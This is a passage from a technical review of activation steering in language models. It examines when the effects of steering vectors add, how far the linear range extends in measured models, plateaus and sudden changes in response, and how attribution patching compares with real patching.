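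That gap can change as steering shifts probability among the tokens, so even these log-odds may not be linear or additive. If B and C form the target concept in the example, its log-odds rise by 3.17 with either vector alone and by 7.61 with both. The interaction of +1.26 arises because probability moves from B to C, which responds more strongly. The effects are guaranteed to add if, for each vector, M is constant across the tokens in the concept and constant across the tokens outside it.

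If none of a concept's tokens has the highest or lowest value of M, the concept's probability approaches zero as α becomes very large in either direction. If all of a concept's tokens have lower M than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability never rises as α increases.

### Costs need not add at any strength

The cross-entropy on a text is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. Lower is better. For the simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering with a small α increases it by

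ΔCE ≈ ½ α² Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the model's predicted next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, so a small step in either direction raises the loss only at second order.

Repeating Taimeskhanov and colleagues' calculation with αM₁ + βM₂ in place of αM gives a result for two vectors that is not in their paper:

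ΔCE ≈ ½ Var(αM₁ + βM₂) = ½ α² Var(M₁) + ½ β² Var(M₂) + αβ Cov(M₁, M₂)

The interaction is αβ Cov(M₁, M₂), where the covariance, like the variances, is taken within each context and then averaged over contexts. The interaction is positive if the two vectors tend to promote and suppress the same tokens, and negative if one tends to undo what the other does.

This interaction shrinks with the square of the strength, like the interaction in log-odds. But the increases in cross-entropy from each vector alone shrink just as fast, so the interaction's share of the total doesn't fall. The increases are therefore additive at small strengths only if the covariance is zero. Suppose each vector alone raises the cross-entropy by 0.02 and the correlation between M₁ and M₂ is 0.5. The separate increases sum to 0.04, but applying both vectors raises the cross-entropy by 0.06. Halving both coefficients reduces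 these figures to 0.01 and 0.015, so the joint increase is still 50% higher than the sum.

The same argument applies to a full transformer if its predictions match the true frequencies of the next token. M then stands for the rate at which a vector changes each logit at α = 0. The network's curvature contributes nothing at second order because it is multiplied by the prediction errors, which average zero. Real models don't meet this condition exactly. On unfamiliar text, or after fine-tuning, the loss may keep a term proportional to α, and a vector may lower the loss when α is small.

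Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, had already derived bounds with a linear gain and a quadratic loss. They measured behavior as the probability of aligned answers minus the probability of misaligned ones, which lies between −1 and 1. If steering separates the two kinds of answer in the last layer, this score is at least

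tanh(cα + arctanh(B₀))

where B₀ is the unsteered score and c is a constant for the model, vector and prompt. On the log-odds scale, this bound is a straight line with slope 2c.

In their analysis of helpfulness, Wolf and colleagues assumed that steering adds random noise to the logits of unrelated answers. Their upper bound on the probability of a correct answer then falls in proportion to α² when α is near zero. Because the bound starts above the true probability, it doesn't force accuracy to fall at once. The probability of a particular answer can still rise or fall in proportion to α, because the linear term disappears only when averaged over the random noise.

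Results from Llama 2 13B fit both shapes. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to turn the behavior score from negative to positive, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only moderately. The size of the gain was harder to predict than its shape. Fitted values of c ranged from 0.5 to 3, while direct estimates from the last layer ranged from 0.1 to 0.4.

If gains grow linearly with steering strength and losses grow quadratically, the ratio of gain to loss is highest when steering is weak. When two vectors are combined, their gains in log-odds may add while their losses do not, so a search that predicts both by addition can choose a mixture with a larger loss than predicted.

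### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared their theorems with the behavior of eleven transformers, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil, lying and math. They plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at a coefficient of 200. Most rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. When they steered early layers, the tokens that rose were less often related to the concept.

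To measure the presence of a concept, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength. A second model, Gemma 3 12B, judged whether each text expressed the concept, and any related word was enough, even in a nonsensical sentence. The curves were mostly sigmoidal, as predicted, but they describe the prediction as only partly confirmed. Early layers gave erratic results, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and "lying" produced less regular curves than "joy". In some cases punctuation became the most likely next token, and the text degenerated before the concept appeared.

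Some irregularities came from the judge. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the concept seemed to appear early, disappear and then return. The early texts contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Giving the judge a more precise prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed much of the early peak. Three instruction-tuned judges gave similar curves, while a small base model was unreliable as a judge.

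The cross-entropy results were the most regular. On a million tokens of web text, every model showed a U-shaped curve around zero.

These experiments confirm the shapes of the effects that the simplified model predicts, but not their sizes. They also test only one vector at a time, so they don't show that two vectors' effects on the log-odds add.

### Steering combined with evidence in the prompt

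More direct evidence comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), which combines one steering vector with examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues asked models whether they would say a given statement, after between 0 and 128 earlier exchanges whose answers matched a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They also varied the steering coefficient, and measured the probability of the answer that fitted the persona.

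They interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief in the persona, and the examples as evidence. In Bayes' rule these contributions add in log-odds, which gives

log-odds = b + aα + γN^κ

where N is the number of examples and a, b, γ and κ are fitted constants. The exponent κ is below 1 because each further example adds less. The formula has no term that combines α and N, so it assumes zero interaction on this scale.

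With these four constants per persona, the formula predicted probabilities at coefficients left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.98 over five personas in Llama 3.1 8B. It was 0.97 to 0.98 in a Qwen and a Gemma model, and 0.98 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It was lower, at 0.87, for personas that the models already favored.

Behavior can still change suddenly when effects on the log-odds are additive. With b = −6, a = 1, γ = 1 and κ = 0.5, the unsteered model reaches a probability of one half at 36 examples. A coefficient of 2 lowers that number to 16, and −2 raises it to 64. With 25 examples, the same vector gives a probability of 0.05 at a coefficient of −2 and 0.73 at 2. The crossover points Bigelow and colleagues predicted had a correlation with the measured ones of 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 in the Qwen model.

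A high correlation across probabilities from near 0 to near 1 doesn't rule out moderate interactions in log-odds, especially at the ends of that range, where large changes in log-odds barely change the probability. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over prompts, and they combined a vector with text, not with another vector.

The additive formula fails at high strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, it held for coefficients between −3 and 3 for some personas but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Beyond those ranges, the probability of matching the persona moved towards 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. This fits the large-coefficient limit, because half the statements called for "Yes" and half for "No", so a model whose answer no longer depended on the prompt would match the persona half the time. At these strengths, a vector that raises the probability when the prompt has few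 examples lowers it when the prompt has many, so changing the output scale cannot make the effects additive.

### From tokens to whole texts

Users usually care about whole texts, and sampling many tokens turns small shifts in each token's probability into large shifts in the text's. Suppose a 200-token text counts as joyful if it contains at least one joyful word, and each token independently has probability p of being a joyful word. The share of joyful texts is then 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰. In the table, each vector multiplies p by five.

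| Unsteered p | Share, unsteered | Share, either vector | Share, both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 10% | 39% | +22 points |
| 0.25% | 39% | 92% | 100% | −44 points |

The share rises steeply once p approaches 1/200, so longer texts reach the threshold with weaker steering. In this example, the effects become additive again on the scale log(−log(1 − share)), which is close to log(200p), because each vector raises log(200p) by log 5. The log-odds of the share would be further from additive.

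If every token has to be acceptable, as in an exact answer or a working program, the chances multiply instead. When each token has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, 82% of 200-token texts succeed. If each vector lowers that chance by 0.3 percentage points, the share falls to 45% with either vector and 25% with both, a smaller loss than the sum of the two separate losses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a similar argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that, as models get larger, exact-match scores can jump while token-level measures improve smoothly.

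Real tokens aren't independent, because each one is conditioned on the text before it. The persona experiments suggest that a few sentences in one style act as evidence for continuing in it, so a small initial shift could grow. Sometimes a short stretch determines how the rest of the text goes. *Blink of an eye* (2025) models such critical windows, including jailbreaks whose success depends on the first few tokens. In that case, the share of texts that show the steered behavior should depend more on the probability of an early choice than on the number of tokens.

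Steering can also change the length of a response. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened responses from about 360 to 1,000 tokens at coefficients of 4 or more. A longer response is more likely to show a trait somewhere, even if the probability per token stays the same. The paper therefore compares other measures on only the first 50 tokens.

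Judge scores add another scale, which has a floor and a ceiling. If a trait scores 80 out of 100 and each of two vectors adds 15 on its own, the joint score cannot reach the predicted 110. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) separately classifies traits as "natural" if they start at 70 or above and gain at most 10 points. Their small gains may reflect the limited room left on the scale.

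A vector that works on fixed answers may also behave differently in free text. Raj found that judged sycophancy rose from 1.35 under negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. A first-order approximation predicts opposite changes for opposite coefficients, so it cannot describe the hallucination result. That result looks more like quadratic degradation from disturbing the model.

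Sampling also limits what a test can detect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that a concept's token probabilities can change substantially while remaining too low for the words to appear in samples, so the measured share barely changes. Small interactions are hard to detect even at moderate shares. With 384 independent texts per run and shares near one half, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points for each share and 5 points for the interaction. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take several times as many texts. The log-odds of two fixed tokens after a fixed text, by contrast, have no sampling error.

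## How far the linear range extends in measured models

By Taylor's theorem, sufficiently small steering effects add, but we have to measure how small they must be in a trained model. Several papers call language models "locally linear", but the phrase has at least three meanings, and a model can be locally linear in two of them even when its steering effects don't add.

### What "locally linear" can mean

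In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025, earlier titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*), Golden builds matrices that reproduce one output of a model almost exactly. Swish, normalization and attention each multiply a number or vector by a factor that depends on the input. Golden saves these factors from a single run, treats them as constants, and computes the Jacobian of the resulting linear network. Multiplying this Jacobian by the input embeddings gives the model's output embedding with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

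Holding an activation function's saved factor fixed reproduces the original output but can mispredict how the output changes. For Swish at x = 2, the saved factor is 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.881, and 0.881 × 2 gives the correct output of 1.762. If x rises to 2.1, the fixed factor predicts that the output will rise by 0.088, but it actually rises by 0.109. The ordinary slope at x = 2 predicts that rise correctly, but multiplying the slope by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.762.

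Golden states that the matrices fail a short distance from the input, and therefore calls the model "pointwise" linear. Golden adds that this matters little for ordinary inputs because word embeddings are isolated points and the model never receives anything in between. Steering does move activations to the points in between, so the exact additivity of a frozen model doesn't carry over to the real one.

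Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) define local linearity differently in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, calling a layer locally linear when its Jacobians at different activations are similar. They take one transformer block at a time and treat its output as a function of the last token's vector alone, holding all earlier positions fixed. This keeps each Jacobian to a manageable size, but the results don't cover a vector added throughout the prompt.

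To compare two Jacobians, Skifstad and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, J = UΣVᵀ. It describes a matrix as a list of input directions (the columns of V), each with a gain (an entry of Σ) and an output direction (a column of U). They keep only the m largest gains and calculate

sim(J₁, J₂) = ‖(U₁Σ₁)ᵀ(U₂Σ₂)‖* / (‖Σ₁‖ ‖Σ₂‖)

where ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values and ‖Σ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared gains. The score lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the two Jacobians send their strongest responses in the same output directions and in similar proportions.

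One study compared 50 Jacobians with one another at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. For arbitrary prompts, their similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, the similarity varied less across layers and was around 0.5 in the middle.

These scores don't bound the error of a first-order prediction. If a block computes f and the push is d, the exact error is

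f(h + d) − f(h) − J(h)d = ∫₀¹ [J(h + sd) − J(h)] d ds

so it depends on how much the Jacobian changes along the path of the push, and on what that change does to d. The similarity score ignores the overall scale of the Jacobians and their input directions. Take f(x) = x + x², whose slope rises from 1 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 1. With one input and one output, any two nonzero slopes have a similarity of 1. Yet the slope at zero predicts a rise of 1 over this interval, and the true rise is 2. The 50 activations also came from different prompts, so the comparison doesn't follow the route that a steering vector takes.

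Skifstad and colleagues also estimated a constant L for each layer, such that a displacement d produces a linearization error of at most ½L‖d‖². This bound held at every layer in ten runs of Gemma 2 2B. In these runs, however, a controller corrected the activation at each layer, whereas an ordinary steering vector passes through the later layers uncorrected. The bound can also hold when the error is a large share of the effect.

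*FishBack* (2026) gives indirect evidence that Jacobians change slowly along a steering path. Its method steers in 30 steps. Recomputing the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as much computation as keeping the first one throughout, and it gave less accurate results because noise in the new estimates outweighed the benefit of updating. Because the result depends on this noise, a noisier estimator would make any real change in the Jacobian look smaller.

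Additivity requires linearity in the third sense, a small remainder. The effect of a push of the intended size must still be close to the slope times the size of the push.

### A formula for the linear range

A single-author July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, proposes a formula for the largest push that meets this condition and tests it on real models. The formula uses the absolute values of the slope s, curvature c and third derivative t of the model's loss along the steering direction, all evaluated at zero strength. In the Taylor expansion, a push of strength α contributes terms of size sα, cα²/2 and tα³/6.

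Let τ be the tolerance, the largest acceptable ratio of the two higher terms to the linear one. The limit is where cα²/2 + tα³/6 = τsα. Dividing by α gives

cα/2 + tα²/6 = τs

and the positive solution is the radius of the linear range:

α* = [−3c + √(9c² + 24τst)] / (2t)

When t is zero, the equation reduces to α* = 2τs/c. The full equation assumes the higher-order terms never cancel, so it underestimates the range when they have opposite signs.

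In the earlier worked example, the first vector's effect alone is α − 0.05α², so s = 1, c = 0.1 and t = 0. At a tolerance of 0.1, the radius is 2, where the slope gives a prediction of 2 and the true effect is 1.8. At a tolerance of 0.5, the post's default, the radius is 10, where the slope gives a prediction of 10, the true effect is 5, and the curve has stopped rising. The default is therefore generous, since it can allow a prediction that is twice the true effect.

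#### From one vector to two

The radius describes one direction, so two vectors can each be within their own radius and still interact. In the same example, with a tolerance of 0.1, the radius is 2 for the first vector and 3.2 for the second. If we add both with equal coefficients and treat the sum as a single direction, the effect is 1.8α − 0.225α² and the radius is 0.8. The mixed term, which neither vector's own curvature includes, causes most of the reduction.

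Checking all three directions limits the interaction. Suppose the error of the first-order prediction is at most a fraction τ of the prediction's size for u alone, for v alone and for both together. The interaction is the joint error minus the two separate errors, so it can't exceed 2τ times the sum of the absolute values of the two predicted effects. With a tolerance of 0.1, the interaction is at most 20% of that sum. In the example at strength 0.8, it is about 7% of the predicted sum.

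#### What the post found

The tests covered eight models: three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 2B, two sizes of Pythia, and two Mamba models, which are not transformers. Each model received 120 inputs. The directions came from seven methods, with random directions as a control. For every direction and input, the author compared the formula's radius with the largest push at which the measured response still passed a linearity test.

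The correlation between the two ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across the models in cases where both could be resolved. This correlation is useful for ranking directions but too weak to set a safe strength for any one of them. It is unclear how much the higher derivatives contribute. On Gemma, using all three numbers predicted the range better than using the slope alone, but Pythia and Mamba had too few samples to show the same gain.

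The post reports that at a coefficient of 1, which many papers use by default, linearity failed on 52% to 100% of the inputs across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, with a median of 92%. It also reports that attribution patching recovered less than half of the real effect.

A coefficient of 1 has no fixed size, so the 92% applies to these directions and not to steering in general. Using loss as the measure probably matters too. When the loss is near a minimum along some direction, the slope s is close to zero, and so is the radius, even if the network responds smoothly. Azizi and colleagues argue that the curvature of such a loss depends mainly on the network after the steered layer and much less on the target behavior. The slope does depend on the target, so a radius calculated for one measure doesn't apply to another.

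The author left out a ninth model, RWKV-7, because its second- and third-derivative estimates were about 1,000 times larger than expected. The suspected cause was the specialized code that runs the model.

#### A linear strength may be a useless one

The author also used the radius to choose steering strengths on an unlearning benchmark, where the goal is to make a model lose specific dangerous knowledge while keeping its general abilities above a set floor. The standard recipe, which steers along ten directions at a fixed, high strength, succeeds. Replacing that strength with the radius removed less of the dangerous knowledge and pushed general ability below the floor at every tolerance tried.

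The strength that worked was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the tightest. The next higher strengths, 25 to 430 times the radius, also broke the floor. The useful range was therefore entirely outside the linear range, and the formula did not indicate where the useful range began or ended.

A second test went better. The author steered a chat model towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with 15 prompts for each trait. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, strengths based on the radius beat the strongest fixed strength on both effect and coherence for 37 of the 45 prompts. The count fell to 29 when the steered model judged itself and to 21 when a small Mistral model did. The comparison also favors the radius-based strengths, because the strongest fixed strength is the most likely to damage the text.

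### Adding two pushes directly

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, measured additivity directly in GPT-2-style models. Their main prompt lists countries and capitals and ends with "The capital of Spain is". They measured the output as the logit of "Madrid" minus the logit of "London". At layer 7 and the last token, they added one direction, then another, then both, over a range of strengths. They report the absolute value of the interaction divided by the sum of the sizes of the separate effects.

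This ratio stayed mostly below 0.20 in a small range around zero and grew outside it. The relative error of the slope's prediction for a single direction followed the same pattern. Both ratios became unreliable at the smallest strengths because they divide by an effect close to zero. The combined push was about 1.4 times as long as either single push.

An interaction of up to a fifth is small enough for a rough search but too large for precise control. The curves come from only one site and one pair of directions. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also compared the gradient's prediction with the effects of single pushes at other sites in the same models. The prediction matched well at some sites and partly at others, and some sites were strongly nonlinear. The linear range therefore varies with layer and token position even when the prompt stays the same.

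### Straight lines in judged behavior

The studies described so far measured logits or losses. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored whole responses in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B with 47 to 52 vectors each, and a judge model scored every response on 67 behaviors, such as concision, empathy and refusal, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each vector, they first found the widest range of coefficients that kept the text fluent. They sampled four responses per prompt at each of five evenly spaced coefficients in that range and fitted a straight line to the scores.

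Straight lines fitted fairly well. A statistical test rejected linearity for 12%, 20% and 23% of prompts in the three models, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Adding a quadratic term typically explained another 6% to 7.5% of the variance. Ong and colleagues conclude that the curvature is real but small.

The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the median failure rate of 92%. Ong and colleagues excluded strengths that damaged the text. Their test also had only four random samples at each strength, so it could miss moderate curvature. They fitted one line over the whole range of positive and negative coefficients instead of extrapolating from the slope at zero. If the effect is aα + bα² and the coefficients are symmetric around zero, the fitted slope is exactly a, however large b is. A fitted line can therefore summarize the data well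 over a range where the first-order approximation is already poor.

#### Forecasts from a linear map

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict all these side effects without steering. From 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary responses per model, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the activations four or five layers after the steered layer from the activations at that layer. They also trained a linear probe rⱼ for each behavior, a vector whose dot product with the later activation estimates the judge's score. The forecast for the effect of vector vᵢ on behavior j is

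(Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

The matrix W is not a Jacobian at any one activation. It is closer to an average slope across ordinary text.

Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of side effects had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measurements, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine similarity of the steering vectors. These correlations are modest, since reliable data would allow 0.79 to 0.91.

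The assumption of linearity seems to cause little of the shortfall. When Ong and colleagues ran the steered model and gave the probes the true change in activations instead of Wvᵢ, the correlations were 0.27 to 0.45, slightly lower than with Wvᵢ in three of the six comparisons. Most of the error therefore came from the probes. A fixed linear map predicts a steering vector's effect across four or five middle layers about as accurately as these probes can detect. The method predicted the size of side effects poorly. Their size depended mostly on the behavior measured, and using each behavior's average response to the other vectors identified the largest effects more accurately.

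Among the pairs with significant side effects in both directions, between 18% and 26% had side effects of opposite sign. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This is consistent with the symmetry of the Hessian, because the two side effects are slopes of different measures and don't have to match. Each side effect also comes from a single vector, so the experiment shows how well linear predictions work for side effects but doesn't measure interactions between vectors.

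### Finding a direction from its slope

A slope can also help to choose a steering vector. The top right singular vector of the Jacobian from an early layer to a later one is the direction in which a tiny push at the early layer causes the largest change at the later one. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), Ayyub and Strand use the top few right singular vectors as steering vectors and call the method Power Steering. It needs about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers.

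The nonlinear counterpart is MELBO, which Mack and Turner introduced in 2024. It fixes the vector's length and searches for the direction that changes the later layer most, running the real model at that length throughout. If the layers in between were linear up to that length, the two methods would have the same best direction, so the difference in their performance is a rough test of how much curvature matters at working strength.

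Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering and MELBO on Qwen3 14B with seven evaluations of risky behavior. Power Steering closely tracked MELBO on the logit difference between answers, but MELBO had a modest advantage when a judge scored sampled text. Both steered more strongly than the usual difference-of-means vectors.

Slopes at zero are evidently good enough to find directions that work at full strength, but this doesn't show that they predict the size of the effect at that strength. A sensitive direction could be the best one available even if the response along it bends sharply. The comparison also didn't involve adding two vectors.

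### Plateaus and sudden changes

In the cases described so far, the error grows gradually with strength. Some responses instead barely change at first and then jump.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gave an early description in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They changed the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token only, moving in 50 steps from one prompt's activation to another's. This is equivalent to steering with the difference between the two activations and raising the coefficient from 0 to 1. At each step they measured how far the final layer's output had moved.

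For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" instead of "very", the output barely moved at first, changed abruptly near the middle, and then barely moved again. For similar prompts, such as two sentences differing only in "mist" and "dust", the output changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions, within which the model's predictions hardly change. On this reading, similar prompts lie in the same region, and dissimilar ones lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

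Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models of both the OLMo and Qwen2 families. It also became sharper over training in the two OLMo models. Models with random weights responded almost linearly, so models learn plateaus during training, and results from small or lightly trained models may overstate the linear range of larger ones. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters. The jump was smoother when interpolating at layer 7 instead of layer 1.

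A path between two dissimilar prompts typically crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of MLP gates changed sign along the way, so the boundaries do not correspond to individual neurons switching on or off. Most of those switches had little combined effect on the output, which is another reason the curvature of single neurons predicts the interaction poorly.

#### Do mixtures of two directions count for less?

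Superposition may cause models to suppress the effects of small interventions. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than their residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions must then overlap slightly, so each active feature also produces faint activity along many others. A model that computes with such features would have to suppress this faint activity while still responding to features that are actually active.

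Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this behavior by combining pairs of directions. They rotated the activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They defined the end of the plateau as the rotation at which this response crosses a threshold. They then repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions in varying proportions.

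Let x and y be the parts of the push along the two directions when the response reaches the threshold, and let x₁ and y₁ be the pushes needed along each direction alone. The measurements fit the curve

(x/x₁)ᵖ + (y/y₁)ᵖ = 1

With p = 2 the curve is an ellipse, and the model responds to a mixture as it does to any other direction. With p above 2 the curve bulges outwards, so a mixture has to go further than a single feature direction. The table gives the average p in Gemma 2 9B. Its last column, calculated from p, shows how far an even mixture must go along each direction, as a share of the distance required when moving along that direction alone.

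| Type of direction | Average p | Share of its own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 2.28 | 74% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 73% |
| Difference of random activations | 2.05 | 71% |
| Random | 2.03 | 71% |
| Principal component of activations | 2.03 | 71% |

Sparse autoencoders are networks that split activations into a large set of candidate features. The first three rows are attempts to find meaningful directions, and the last three are controls. Directions made from concepts also gave p above 2 in five other models, at later layers and with addition instead of rotation. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned such directions into random ones, p fell steadily towards 2.

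The difference is consistent but small. An even mixture of two concept directions has to go only about 6% further than a mixture that followed the ellipse. For steering, it matters more that in every row, two vectors at 80% of their own thresholds leave the model on its plateau when applied alone but move it off when applied together. This large positive interaction would disappear only if p were very large.

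The exponent doesn't show whether responses are linear, because the response here is a distance, and distances don't add even in a linear network. When the downstream effects of two pushes are perpendicular, their lengths combine by the Pythagorean theorem, which also gives p = 2. The exponent describes which mixtures have equal effects, not how the effect grows with strength.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider other explanations. Plateaus might be a general robustness unrelated to error correction, or the model might be pulling unusual activations back towards typical ones. Preliminary searches for directions with high p also found some that did not behave like features.

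Plateaus are probably not universal. Janiak and colleagues also saw them in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but named Gemma as a notable exception. The 2026 experiments did find them in Gemma 2 9B, but with a different kind of perturbation. Shih and colleagues measured a nearly proportional response in a Qwen model over a 77-fold range of vector lengths, which doesn't look like a plateau.

### When a correct slope points to the wrong strength

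On a plateau, the slope at zero can be perfectly accurate and still be a bad guide to steering. Suppose a vector changes the log-odds by

0.1α + 6 / (1 + e^(−4(α − 3)))

relative to a negligible starting value. There is a gentle slope at first and a jump of 6 around α = 3.

| Strength | Slope's prediction | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 6.29 |

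Up to a strength of about 1.5, the actual effect differs from the slope's prediction by at most 10% of that prediction. But someone who used the slope to get an effect of 3 would choose a strength of 30, which is ten times too high. Someone who tested only weak interventions might conclude that the vector has no effect.

The radius formula fails here as well. With a tolerance of 0.1, it gives a linear range of 4.7, which extends past the jump. The second and third derivatives at zero are very small, and the jump comes from higher terms that the formula leaves out, as the LessWrong post warns. A few runs at increasing strengths would reveal the jump.

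Now suppose that a second vector pushes in the same direction, so that the two strengths add. At 0.5 each, the separate effects are 0.050 each and the joint effect is 0.102, which is almost perfectly additive. At 1.5 each, the separate effects sum to 0.33 but the joint effect is 3.30, so the vectors strongly reinforce each other. At 4 each, the separate effects sum to 12.6 but the joint effect is 6.8, so the vectors are strongly redundant. Only the additive regime can be predicted from the slope.

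#### Why averages can look linear

The jump comes at different strengths for different prompts, so averaging over prompts can turn many jumps into a straight line. If each prompt switches from one answer to the other at its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 10, then a push of 2 switches 20% of the prompts. Two such pushes along the same direction switch 40%, so the effects add exactly on average.

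No individual prompt behaves that way. For the 20% of prompts with thresholds below 2, either push alone is enough, so the interaction is −1. For the 20% with thresholds between 2 and 4, only both pushes together work, so the interaction is +1. The interaction averages zero across prompts, but its root mean square is 0.63. We can therefore use a straight average curve to predict how many prompts will switch, but not which ones.

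If thresholds differ this much, one fixed strength will be too weak for some prompts and needlessly strong for others. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with this in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They found separate basins along steering directions, which are regions towards which the model's layers pull nearby activations. Steering moved activations from one basin to another. When they adjusted the strength so that each activation crossed into the next basin, steering from one language to another worked significantly better than with a fixed strength.

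## Attribution patching compared with real patching

Researchers have tested the first-order approximation far more often in interpretability work than in steering work. Attribution patching estimates the effects of thousands of patches from gradients alone, and researchers check these estimates by running some of the patches.

A patch is a steering vector with a coefficient of 1. If a component has the activation a in the unpatched run and a′ on the other prompt, the displacement is δ = a′ − a, and the real effect is

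f(a + δ) − f(a)

where f is the output measure as a function of that activation. Attribution patching uses the same δ but replaces the rest of the model with its slope:

g·δ

where g is the gradient of f at a. The difference between the two numbers is the first-order error, which a steering vector also has, with αu in place of δ. Each comparison covers only one strength, so it can't show where the linear range ends, but a single study can cover thousands of displacements.

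### A fast estimate for finding candidates

Attribution patching needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts, to record the activations, and one backward pass, which gives the gradient for every activation at once. When Nanda proposed the method, he estimated how much less compute it would need on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching every head separately at every position in a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching needs the equivalent of about four, or about 30,000 times less. The difference is larger for single neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

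Nanda justified the approximation by arguing that the two prompts differ in only one detail, so each patch should be a small, local change. He intended the method for finding candidate components, which researchers would then check with real patches. He was more concerned about underestimates than overestimates, because an underestimate can hide an important component, while an overestimate wastes one check.

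Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used attribution patching to score the connections between components instead of the components themselves. In a small transformer that completes Python docstrings, their estimates agreed weakly with the effects of real patches. A linear fit had a slope of 0.53 and explained 27% of the variance in the real effects (R² = 0.27). They conclude from the slope that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

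That conclusion is probably too strong, because scatter alone flattens a fitted line. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52. With that correlation, a slope of 0.53 implies that the real effects were spread about as widely as the estimates, so the slope was low more because the estimates were noisy than because they were inflated.

For one outlying connection, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. The response rose steeply and then flattened, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the effect. Other outliers had the same concave shape.

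Even so, on two of three tasks, ranking connections by these estimates recovered known circuits better than an established method based on real patches. Predicting the effect of a mixture is a harder test because it depends on the sizes of the effects, while a ranking only has to place the large ones near the top.

Syed and colleagues also point out that the method fails completely when the effect of patching is measured by the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched models' predictions. This divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum on the unpatched run. The gradient there is therefore zero, and every component gets a score of zero.

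### When two paths nearly cancel

Kramár and colleagues traced many of attribution patching's misses to saturated attention, and others to cancellation between direct and indirect effects. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the slope overstates the indirect effect by just 11%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, which is a hundred times too small.

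Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, only the direct effect of 1 remains. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of these estimates, leaving out the component's own layer, where blocking would make the estimate zero. In a 24-layer model where one layer carries the whole indirect effect, the average is about 0.044. This is 44 times the original estimate and large enough to get the component checked. It is still less than half the true effect and has lost its sign, so GradDrop does not help predict what two interventions will do together.

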